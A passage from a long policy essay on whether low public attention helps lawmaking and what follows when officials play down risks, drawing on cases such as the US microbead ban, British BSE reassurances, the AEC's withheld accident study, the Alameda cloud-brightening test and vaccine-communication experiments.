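*Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support* (Baker, 2016) found a similar result in more than 6,000 congressional votes from 1971 to 2010. Baker compared members of the two parties who had otherwise identical voting records, and took each president's priorities from the latest State of the Union speech. On those priorities, members of the opposition were about 6% less likely to support the president's position. The gap was about 12% larger on the issues that got the most time in the speech than on those that got the least. But it widened this way only under divided government,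 when the opposition controlled at least one chamber. Baker suggests that this is because Congress then votes on more bills that the president opposes.

A gap of 6% can decide a close vote, but it is too small to account for gridlock. It also stayed roughly constant over forty years in which the parties moved far apart. Both studies measure the president's involvement, not public attention, and a president can champion a measure that few voters notice. The studies therefore support the advice to keep the president away more than the broader claim that obscurity helps. Both also omit the many uncontroversial bills that pass without a recorded vote.

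Lee's later work with James Curry suggests that Congress makes bipartisan deals in public too. According to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?*, they found that new laws are as bipartisan as ever. Of 254 priorities declared by majority parties, which are rarely obscure issues, only 10 (4%) ended in a clear win without minority support. But Roll Call found that the parties opposed each other in a record 85.3% of recorded votes in 2025, up from 74.6% in 2023, the previous record. Both findings can be true, because many recorded votes concern nominations or procedure, and bills without enough support from both parties often never become law.

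### How Congress banned microbeads

One law on Yglesias and Bazelon's list banned plastic microbeads, the tiny abrasive grains in some face scrubs and toothpastes. Researchers had found them in the Great Lakes in 2012, and environmental groups took the findings to state legislatures. Illinois passed the first state ban in 2014. Other states followed with their own definitions and deadlines.

In March 2015 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Fred Upton, its Republican chairman, introduced a bill to ban plastic microbeads nationwide. California passed a strict state ban that October. Several manufacturers had already promised to phase out the beads, and the industry preferred one national rule to a growing number of different state laws. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 7 December, and the Senate passed it eleven days later by unanimous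 consent, a procedure that any single senator could have stopped. Neither chamber recorded how its members voted. Barack Obama signed the bill before the end of the year.

The industry got a law that overrode state rules on the same products, as technology companies later sought to do with state AI laws. The ban applied only to products that people rinse off, so it left out make-up and detergents. But unlike several state laws, it made no exception for biodegradable plastics, and it took effect sooner than California's. This was a good result for a bill that hardly anyone outside the industry and the environmental groups was following.

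Low public attention probably helped, because nobody had a reason to make face scrubs a partisan issue. But the manufacturers wanted a federal law only because public campaigns had succeeded in the states.

### Takeovers and executive pay

Cosmetics companies could replace microbeads fairly cheaply. When a rule threatens something managers care about more, they have a stronger reason to use the advantages that low salience gives them. The main finding of Culpepper's (2010) book on quiet politics is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

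He tested this on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. These have long been routine in Britain and the United States but were once extremely rare in continental Europe and Japan. In *Corporate Control and Political Salience*, Culpepper (2012) explains that a takeover can undo settlements over wages, health care and pensions. The rules therefore matter to many workers, though few voters pay attention to them.

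Culpepper compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that takeover rules depended on what the managers of large firms wanted rather than on which parties were in government. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review on the blog Understanding Society, managers got the rules they favoured in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. French managers accepted a more active takeover market while German managers kept more protection, even though French politicians are the ones who tend to denounce free markets.

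In 1997, a Dutch committee met to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members included representatives of listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange, but no unions. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept their takeover defences, which was what they most wanted.

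The Japanese case is less clear-cut. In 2005 the internet company Livedoor made a hostile bid connected with a broadcasting group, and the press covered it intensely. The bid failed, and other companies rushed to find takeover defences. The Japan Economic Foundation notes that a study group at the economy ministry had been examining such defences since September 2004. Culpepper told a seminar in Tokyo that executives had played a major role in framing the debate, with help from bureaucrats (The Japan Times, *Governance rules often spun by managers*, 2007). The public can follow a takeover battle closely without taking much interest in the rules that result.

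Managers have several advantages when voters are indifferent. Legislators and journalists defer to their expertise, and managers often sit on the working groups that write the first draft of a policy. Culpepper (2012) argues in *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* that politicians have little reason to learn the subject and challenge managers, because doing so would win them few votes.

Executive pay is his contrasting case. The managers, their expertise and their lobbyists are much the same, but voters care about pay. That gives parties a reason to act and journalists a reason to learn the details, and managers lose much of their advantage. Swiss voters, for example, approved a measure against "fat-cat salaries" even though business was united in opposing it.

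The comparison is useful, but takeover rules and pay differ in more than salience. Pay is easier to understand, and managers who defend their own salaries have an obvious conflict of interest. Issues also tend to become salient after a scandal, when business is already in a weak position, so some of what looks like an effect of attention may come from the scandal.

Business can also win in public, since some of the people drawn in by the attention may take its side. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Swiss companies helped to defeat a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave. They also cite a loud public campaign by German banks against European capital requirements, which make banks hold a cushion against losses. The banks persuaded other businesses and unions that the rules would reduce lending to small firms, and the EU loosened the requirements.

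### When European business lost

A larger test comes from the European Union, where the European Commission proposes laws and national governments, meeting in the Council, adopt them. The European Parliament usually has an equal say, but on some subjects the Council only has to consult it. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 non-state participants, 63% of them businesses or business associations. (Some organisations appear more than once.)

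For each issue, the officials placed every participant's preferred outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. They also marked the final outcome and the reversion point, which is what would have happened without an agreement, nearly always the status quo. If x is a group's preferred outcome, R the reversion point and O the final outcome, the group's success is

s = |x − R| − |x − O|

A positive score means the law moved policy closer to what the group wanted. Business groups averaged −1.82, and citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organisations, averaged 25.16. About 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups gained and 44% lost.

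The averages depended heavily on how much the interest groups disagreed and on whether the Parliament had an equal say:

| Type of issue | Average success of business | Average success of citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| High conflict | −8.65 | 28.13 |
| Low conflict | 9.57 | 15.76 |
| Parliament has equal say | −2.64 | 30.78 |
| Parliament only consulted | 23.59 | 14.05 |

After allowing for other differences, Dür and colleagues found that business and citizen groups did about equally well when conflict was low or the Parliament had only a limited role. Business did worse as conflict rose or when the Parliament had an equal say. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, business gained 7.74 on average.

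These scores do not show that citizen groups control EU policy. The groups often wanted large changes, so they could gain a lot and still end up far from their goal. On the typical issue, the final outcome was closer to the business position than to theirs. More than a third of the business participants wanted exactly the reversion point, so they could not score above zero, although the main findings held when they were excluded. The study also starts from proposals the Commission had already made, so it would miss any that business had blocked before then.

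Dür and colleagues found that press coverage had no measurable effect on the success of groups in general. This does not directly test Culpepper's claim that coverage hurts business in particular. They also chose nearly all the proposals from those that at least two of five leading newspapers had mentioned, which left out the least publicized ones. They did find that business did better when fewer groups fought over a proposal and elected members had less power over it. Those conditions often accompany low salience but are distinct from it.

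### One rule in two settings

One dispute was over how much noise car tyres may make. Traffic noise harms health, and the limits were part of a wider regulation on vehicle safety. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted to keep the existing limits, which were also the reversion point (0 on the scale). Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger-car tyres (100 on the scale). Motoring associations, the Commission and the Parliament took positions in between. The final limits ranged from 70 to 74 decibels depending on the width of the tyre, and the Commission official placed that outcome at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 75 and the manufacturers −75.

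In such an open dispute, environmental groups can ask members of the Parliament to toughen the proposal and publicly embarrass companies that defend noisy roads. The manufacturers can warn of higher prices and lost jobs, or claim that quieter tyres grip less well in the rain, and their opponents can answer each claim.

Suppose instead that national officials and industry engineers had set the limits in a technical committee, without environmental groups and with little role for the Parliament. The manufacturers would hold most of the test data and could spend months disputing how to measure noise. Delay would not hurt them, since the old limits would stay in force. Environmental groups could threaten to publicise the talks only if they knew what was happening in them. The committee might still write a better rule in some respects, because engineers could admit privately which limits their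 tyres already met.

Whether a closed process is better than an open one then depends on how likely each is to produce a rule. Suppose that a closed committee was certain to agree on an outcome of 30, while an open process would produce 75 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The open process is better on average if its chance of success is above 30/75, or 40%. In the EU that chance is usually high. According to Dür and colleagues, 108 of the 125 proposals in one count for 2008 eventually passed, and only 8 lapsed or were withdrawn. This is partly because the Commission generally proposes only what it expects to pass. Most bills in the US Congress fail, so an American reformer has a stronger reason to accept the weaker rule from a closed process.

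This largely reconciles the case for Secret Congress with Culpepper's evidence. Quiet can help a compromise pass, but it also gives more weight to organised groups that already take part in the negotiations. These need not be companies. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that powerful unions in Denmark have also benefited from quiet deals. A safety regulator or an environmental group with good engineers and a permanent seat in the negotiations might benefit too. People who would be harmed by a technology that doesn't exist yet are unlikely to have engineers or a seat.

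### Acting first and being judged later

The democratic objection is that voters can't control decisions they don't know about. Culpepper argues that governments respond to voters only when they think voters are paying attention, and that media feedback corrects politicians' mistakes. A politician who deliberately keeps a bill obscure weakens that feedback. One reader of the Secret Congress essay asked whether its argument made policy journalism counterproductive, since informing people about an issue raises its salience. If the argument is right, policy journalism is sometimes counterproductive.

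Defenders of quiet lawmaking can reply that voters elect representatives to use their judgement, and can remove them afterwards. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort. He then took several positions they disliked, and gave up the seat in 1780 when he was clearly going to lose it. Most laws will also be obscure whatever anyone does because, as Culpepper accepts, the public has a limited attention span and can discipline politicians on only a few issues.

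This reply works only if voters can connect a result with the people responsible. According to the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), they must notice an effect, trace it to something the government did, and see what their own representative contributed. Burke's voters knew what he had done, but a voter who disliked the microbead ban could read the law without being able to look up how most members had voted. Making these connections is harder with safety rules, because nobody sees the accident that a successful rule prevents, and a weak rule may do no visible damage until the officials responsible for it have left office.

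The reply is therefore strongest when the law is public, the votes are on record and a later legislature can reverse the decision. It is much weaker when a mistake could cause irreversible harm, because voting out the people who made it would not undo the damage.

### Are quiet laws easier to repeal?

A law passed without public support may still last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He found that a reform lasts if it changes the institutions and interests around it, so that powerful groups come to depend on the new arrangement.

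Airline deregulation is one of his successes. Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes in 1978, and the agency that had controlled them closed a few years later. Airlines rebuilt their networks around the new rules, and no strong coalition wanted the old system back. The tax reform of 1986 did worse, although it drew a lot of public attention and had wide support in both parties. It removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the groups that wanted tax breaks remained, and Congress gradually restored many of the breaks.

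The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 gave older Americans better protection against large medical bills and charged better-off retirees an extra tax to pay for it. It passed with large majorities, but many retirees already had similar cover and were furious when they learned about the tax. Congress repealed most of the law in 1989. A law passed with little public attention risks repeal if it imposes a burden that people will notice later, because its supporters have not had to defend that burden in public.

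Patashnik's work suggests that whether a reform lasts depends less on publicity at the time of passage than on who has a stake in the law afterwards. He did not compare quiet reforms with noisy ones, however, or give a repeal rate for either. Obama's health care law passed in 2010 after a very public fight, with no Republican votes for its final version. Yet it survived the Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017, partly because millions had gained insurance.

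Few safety rules create such a large group of defenders, since people rarely know that a rule has spared them an injury. Whether a rule lasts then depends largely on what it costs companies to keep following it. Companies that have already replaced microbeads have little to gain from bringing them back. But a company that must pay for inspections every year will always have a reason to ask for fewer, and if nobody else is following the subject, it may get them without a repeal.

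## What happens when a risk is played down to avoid alarm?

Officials who play down a risk go further than supporters of a quiet bill, who leave the facts where anyone can look them up. These officials want people to believe there is little to worry about, usually because they fear that people would otherwise panic.

### Do people panic?

Sociologists who study disasters have looked for panic since the early 1950s and found very little of it. Enrico Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, concluded that people flee without regard for others only when they believe that they are about to be trapped, that a way out is still open but closing, and that nobody will help them. Few disasters meet all three conditions. On 11 September 2001, most people in the World Trade Center below the floors that the aircraft struck walked down the stairs in fairly good order, and about 99% of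 them survived. Emergency planners more often face the opposite problem, in which people who hear a warning check it with neighbours, wait for confirmation, and leave late or not at all.

Officials tend to expect the public to panic. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that this expectation is itself harmful, because officials who fear panic withhold information that people could use to protect themselves.

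Most of this research concerns people in immediate physical danger, but officials who play down the risks of a food or a technology usually fear that large numbers of people will take precautions. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. They had spent two days hearing the company and the authorities contradict each other, and leaving for a few days was a sensible precaution. Similarly, shoppers can empty a supermarket if each buys one extra packet of pasta. People rarely panic, but many reasonable precautions together can still be very expensive for somebody. In the late 1980s, the British government feared that shoppers would stop buying beef.

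### British beef

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. Officials kept the discovery from the public during the first half of 1987. An official inquiry later said this embargo should not have happened, The Independent reported. John Wilesmith, a ministry scientist, soon traced the infection to cattle feed that contained meat and bone meal. He also thought, wrongly, that the disease had come from sheep with scrapie, a similar illness. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm, so his theory suggested that BSE would not harm them either.

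In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood agreed that a risk to humans was remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. Later that year the government banned the use of cattle brain, spinal cord and some other offal in human food. The ban was a valuable protection and broader than anything the working party had asked for, but the government played down its importance for public health.

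In May 1990 vets found that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, although cats were not known to catch scrapie. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that British beef was safe for everyone to eat. According to the inquiry findings printed in The Telegraph, Acheson did not explain that he thought beef was safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts that might be infective. The inquiry also criticised his successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, for misleading statements.

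According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not conceal the growing evidence against the scrapie theory. But nobody told the public that the perceived likelihood of BSE spreading to humans had changed. People could have worked this out from scientific journals, but not from what ministers said.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. Beef sales collapsed, and within a week the European Union had banned British beef exports. The government then destroyed millions of cattle. In October 2000 the BSE Inquiry reported that more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying, most of them young. The British death toll eventually reached 178. The Telegraph put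 the cost to taxpayers at more than £5 billion.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded that the government had pursued a policy of "sedation" to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports, but had not deliberately lied. Officials sincerely thought that the disease would not spread to people. Phillips still judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and said that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

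Many of the victims had probably eaten infected meat in the 1980s, before the offal ban, so candour in 1990 would have come too late for them. The inquiry's more worrying finding was that the reassurance also reached the people enforcing the precautions. A government can't easily persuade the public that a tissue is harmless while keeping its inspectors alert to the danger. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had heard that beef was safe in any case, so they had little reason to make sure they removed every piece of spinal cord. In 1995 government vets found that some slaughterhouses were still leaving it in.

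The advice that ministers received suffered too. According to The Independent, the inquiry found that expert committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments for fear of alarming the public. Sornette (2025) describes similar failures before industrial accidents in *Mastering Uncertainty*. His study with Dmitry Chernov of more than 500 disasters found that people inside the organisations had typically suppressed signs of danger. A study of disasters alone can't show how often such suppression does no harm, but this one suggests that the failures over BSE were not peculiar to Britain.

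The officials who handled BSE were unlucky as well as wrong. If BSE had turned out to be as harmless to people as scrapie, they might have been praised for saving an industry from a baseless scare. But they could have avoided both silence and alarm by saying that the risk looked small, that they were unsure of it, and that they were removing certain tissues for this reason. Astronomers now publish similarly small and uncertain odds for asteroid impacts.

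### The accident study that stayed in the drawer

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had tried openness first. In 1957 it published WASH-740, a study of what might happen if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. WASH-740 estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC put the chance of such an accident at perhaps one in a million per reactor per year, but this figure came from a poll of experts, and the AEC admitted that nobody knew the true one. Critics of nuclear power quoted the death toll without the odds. Time magazine later judged that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument.

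In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked it to update the study. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the new damage estimates were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case, because reactors had grown larger and contained more radioactive material. The AEC tried to offset these estimates with a proper estimate of how likely an accident was. One contractor, with very little operating data, could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean two a year. A second method gave odds between one accident in 100 million years of reactor operation and one in 10 quadrillion. The staff decided that both estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

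Wellock, the historian of the agency that succeeded the AEC as regulator, points out that the update was not secret, since people knew about it and kept asking for it. The AEC refused requests from antinuclear groups and then one from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, but promised him a new study. The antinuclear group WISE International calls this an eight-year cover-up and says the AEC feared more opposition to new reactors. Both accounts are probably right. A death toll without a believable probability would have misled readers, and the AEC knew it would make them overestimate the danger.

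In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for the update, and the AEC decided that it had to let it go. (WISE International credits a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which may have been part of the same effort.)

The threat also led the AEC to change its position on a new study. It had hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of accidents, but James Ramey, an influential commissioner, did not want him to examine their consequences. Ramey joked that he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life. In May 1973 he agreed to the full study, since newspapers were about to publish a figure of 45,000 deaths anyway and leaving out the consequences would do little to prevent alarm.

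The commissioners expected Rasmussen to confirm that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. His draft of August 1974 put it at one in 17,000, about 60 times higher, but predicted much milder consequences. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and faults that could disable several safety systems at once, rather than from the huge pipe break that regulators had planned for. The AEC had therefore been reassuring itself as well as the public. The methods available in 1965 were too crude for Rasmussen's calculation, but the AEC might have started working on one sooner if it had published the update and had to defend its odds.

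Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The withheld update was only a small part of the reason. In 1971 a federal court had harshly criticised the AEC for neglecting environmental law, and at hearings in 1972 opponents accused it of silencing one of its own staff who disagreed about emergency cooling. Its conflicting duties to promote and regulate reactors were probably a bigger problem than any one document. The update did damage because it seemed to confirm what critics already said about the AEC.

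### Twenty minutes in Alameda

Marine cloud brightening is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying fine sea salt particles into clouds over the ocean so that the clouds reflect more sunlight. It is a form of geoengineering, a subject that climate scientists long avoided. In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began testing a sprayer on the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to see whether the sprayer produced particles of the right size. It was far too small to change the weather. They had planned to run it for months, but the city stopped them after about 20 minutes of spraying.

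The mayor had learned of the test from the *New York Times*. City officials complained about the secrecy and said the test broke the museum's lease, which allowed only museum-related activities. The city's own consultants then found no measurable risk to health, but the council voted unanimously in June to keep the experiment closed.

A year later Hiar (2025), in *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*, described more than 400 documents that the university had released under an open records request. They suggest that the team had kept quiet on purpose. In August 2023, before a meeting with museum officials, a team member texted that it would be best to get help with an air quality review first, but "I'd avoid scaring them overly". That November a public relations adviser told the researchers not to mention the Alameda study to a reporter from National Public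 Radio. The broadcaster later said that the researchers had discussed the study with its reporter anyway, and that the story had come out five months afterwards.

In SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025), a collection of responses from people in the field, programme director Sarah Doherty admits that the controversy over the research had made the team too cautious and that it "waited too long" to tell the wider public. International experts had reviewed the programme's plans, according to the University of Washington's *Governance, Engagement and the CAARE Facility*, and museum visitors could watch the sprayer and ask questions. But experts who judge an experiment sound can't agree to it on behalf of the people who live nearby.

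The documents also included a 2023 research plan for a larger test, which would brighten clouds over 3,900 square miles of ocean, an area larger than Puerto Rico. The team sent the plan to a possible funder, and the larger test depended on the success of the one in Alameda. Doherty denies that the programme was working towards such an experiment, and says the plan contained theoretical descriptions based on publicly available papers. Daniele Visioni, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell University, told Hiar that even a test of that size would be unlikely to alter weather patterns. Both may well be right, but the mayor had asked in 2024 where the technology was leading, and the city learned of the plan from a journalist.

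Earlier notice might not have saved the test. Harvard researchers had publicised their own geoengineering experiment for years and had an advisory committee for it. They still cancelled a flight in Arctic Sweden in 2021 after Indigenous people and environmentalists accused them of sidelining local groups. Publicising a project isn't enough if the people most affected have no say in it. David Keith, who helped to lead the Harvard project, argues instead that if scientists need broad agreement before they can study a controversial subject, they won't study it at all.

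Two other programmes have done better. Australian scientists have tested similar sprayers over the Great Barrier Reef, and another group is trying to thicken sea ice in northern Canada. Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs the Centre for Climate Repair at Cambridge, told SRM360 that local and Indigenous people take an active part in both, as well as being consulted beforehand. This evidence is limited, because Fitzgerald works in the field and there are only two examples. The Australian researchers also had an easier case to make because they hope to protect a reef that local people depend on, while Alameda had nothing in particular to gain. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that people will reject geoengineering research whenever they hear about it.

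### What honesty costs

Unlike case histories, experiments can show, at least on a small scale, what would have happened if officials had been open. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested messages on more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Some read a vague, reassuring description of a vaccine, while others read a specific one that disclosed either good or bad features.

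People who learned about drawbacks were less willing to accept the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. The vague message did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

The drop in vaccine acceptance is serious. In an epidemic, some people who turn down a good vaccine will die, even if they think better of the health ministry. If the authorities needed people's cooperation only once and were sure of their facts, they might reasonably emphasize the benefits, but they would have to make specific, true claims, because vague reassurance gained them nothing. Authorities that will need people to believe them again next winter have a good reason to accept the drop.

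That reason is stronger if the reassurance may turn out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

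Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the speaker equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine, so admitting uncertainty had reduced neither. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the confident version. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations for both measures, a small to moderate effect. The cautious announcement had been wrong too, since 40% is outside its range, so just hearing that the figure might change seems to have limited the fall.

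Stedtnitz et al. found much the same among 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range for safety and effectiveness did not put people off at first, and it partly protected their confidence when the results were worse than expected but still within the range.

Officials should sound as sure as the evidence allows, so these findings are not a reason to stress doubt in every case. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its guidance on vaccines and autism from stating that there was no link to saying that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reported that when researchers showed the two versions to nearly 3,000 Americans, those who read the new one thought vaccines riskier and were less willing to have them. The evidence on this question is clear, so the new wording misled people by overstating the doubt, whereas ministers' statements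 on beef had understated it.

Openness probably helps most with sceptics. In British experiments on vaccines and nuclear power, summarised by The Communication Initiative, people who started out neutral or hostile found balanced messages more trustworthy than persuasive ones. Officials who play down a risk are often trying to calm these same people. However, all these studies used short messages, and most measured reactions within minutes. They can't show how people react when they hear the same assurance for years and then learn it was wrong, as British beef eaters did.

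### Why trust is slow to return

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and colleagues gave 103 university students 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant near their home, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news affected trust far more than good news. The only good item with a very strong effect was the creation of a board of local people with legal power to shut the plant down.

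Slovic offered several explanations. An accident or a lie is a definite event, while good management mostly consists of nothing happening. People give bad news more weight than good news and tend to find its sources more credible. Distrust also sustains itself because people avoid those they distrust and so miss experiences that might change their minds.

Some of this asymmetry is good reasoning. A fire is much stronger evidence about a plant than one day without a fire, so a sensible person's trust should fall faster than it rises. The students were also predicting their own reactions, which people are not always good at. Later work suggests that prior trust also matters a great deal. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry had less trust in it after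 both good and bad news, and those who distrusted nuclear power judged even good news less positive than other people did. If that is right, a single reassurance exposed as misleading may do limited harm to a body that people trust, but it will be very hard to recover from for one they already suspect, as many Americans suspected the AEC.

Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the common view that public trust is in general decline, drawing on past studies and on the aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident. Distrust may also be healthy when officials deserve it, but it does damage when people still disbelieve them after they have started telling the truth.

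### After the reassurance fails

Britain at first became very strict. From 1996 the government kept nearly all cattle over 30 months old out of human food, which was sensible because older animals were much more likely to carry advanced infection. In December 1997 it also banned the sale of beef on the bone, although its scientific advisers considered the risk very small. Many people ridiculed the ban, and the government lifted it in England two years later. Ministers had just seen what happened to their predecessors and could hardly risk being wrong again, even about a tiny danger. Overcorrection of this kind is a further harm that the original reassurance does to the public.

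The second reaction was disbelief. By August 1999 the EU was satisfied with Britain's new controls and allowed beef exports to resume, but France kept its own ban until 2002, even after losing in the European Court of Justice. Distrust explains only part of the delay, because French ministers had doubts about British beef but also wanted to please French farmers.

Playing down the risk of BSE may also have reduced vaccination. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested, wrongly, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. The government correctly said that the vaccine was safe, but the share of English children who had it by the age of two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Commentators often blamed BSE, which is plausible, because ministers had wrongly told the public not to worry about that too. But newspapers also gave Wakefield's claim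 enormous coverage, and nobody has shown how much each contributed to the fall.

Some more direct evidence suggests that distrust can spread from one claim to others. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccine said statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of those who had become more sceptical felt that key information was missing. These people were already hesitant, though, and may have been looking for reasons to be sceptical.

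The American nuclear case is weaker evidence for either reaction. Separating the regulator from the promoter was hardly an overcorrection, because it fixed a real conflict of interest. The case fits disbelief better. The summary of Rasmussen's final report, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, said that accidents would do less harm than earlier studies had led people to believe. Later research has mostly supported this, but critics attacked the report harshly, partly with good reason. It contained errors, and its summary compared uncertain estimates for reactors with well-measured risks such as air crashes, a comparison that Ramey had wanted partly for public relations. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for parts of the report. Two months later a stuck valve and a series of operators' mistakes caused the accident at Three Mile Island, which was much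 the kind of accident that Rasmussen had warned about.

The Alameda council banned a sprayer that its own consultants thought harmless, but it was also worried about what would follow, which no health assessment of the sprayer could settle. The ban was therefore not a plain case of overcorrection. The test's failure hurt later research. In June 2024 Doherty wrote to colleagues, in an email that Hiar obtained, that the use of government aircraft "isn't going to happen any time soon". Donald Trump's return to office the following January would probably have ruled it out anyway. Florida banned geoengineering in 2025, but conspiracy theories about aircraft trails, which are decades older than the Alameda test, contributed heavily to that ban.

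Britain recovered slowly from BSE, and more than nine years passed before a government could say that more beef was safe to eat and have most people believe it. In 2000 the government set up a separate Food Standards Agency, which promised in a statement printed by Just Food that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so". The agency held its board meetings in public and published its risk assessments. In 2003 it advised that the government could safely replace the 30-month rule with testing of older cattle. Ministers did so in November 2005, with little public protest.

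## Can it help to treat a policy response as unserious?

The officials who reassured people about beef and reactors wanted them to worry less. In the 1990s, many campaigners for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions publicized the danger of climate change as much as they could, but tried to stop anyone from taking seriously proposals to prepare for a hotter climate.

### The reasoning and its conditions

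Sometimes the unwelcome remedy is a fallback, and the worry is moral hazard, a weaker will to prevent the harm. At other times it is an extreme proposal that might discredit more modest measures. The reasoning is the same in both cases:

1. If influential people take the remedy seriously, a better policy will lose support.
2. Ridicule or silence can stop them from taking it seriously.
3. The lost support would do more harm than the remedy would do good.

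If all this is true, ridicule makes people safer. But a better policy may lose support among companies and keep it among voters, or the other way round. Ridicule also has to influence everyone who might take up the remedy, including people who would profit from it. If it influences only scientists and campaigners, it leaves the discussion to less careful people.

For a fallback, some simple algebra shows how much harm the lost support would have to do. Let D₀ be the damage that remains if prevention goes ahead at full strength, D₁ the larger damage that remains if the fallback weakens prevention, and f the share of the damage that the fallback removes. Taking the fallback seriously does more harm than good only if

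(1 − f) D₁ > D₀

A fallback that removes a fifth of the damage does net harm only if it weakens prevention enough to raise the damage, before that reduction, by more than 25%. If it removes half, the damage would have to more than double. The danger is greatest when people overestimate how much damage the fallback removes, because they then give up a lot of prevention for little protection. If prevention would be weak even without the fallback, ridiculing the fallback removes its protection and does little to strengthen prevention.

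Moral hazard is common in some areas of life and hard to find in others. In *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming* (2022), Ostrander recounts how the geographer Ian Burton learned in the late 1950s that levees on American rivers held back moderate floods but gave people a false sense of safety. More people sometimes built homes behind a new levee, so a flood large enough to overtop it could do more damage than before. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* cites mixed evidence from driving. Each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers was associated with about 2% more road deaths, but there is no evidence that seat belt laws led to riskier driving. This is probably because insurance removes a cost that careless drivers would otherwise pay, while a driver wearing a seat belt still wants to avoid a crash. By that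 reasoning, a climate fallback is more likely to tempt an oil company than a family living on a flood plain.

### Climate adaptation

Adaptation means adjusting to a changed climate, such as by raising sea walls or planting crops that survive drought. Mitigation means cutting the emissions that cause the change. *Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007) reports that policymakers in the 1980s understood adaptation to be an important option. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, wrote in its first major report that some warming might already be unavoidable.

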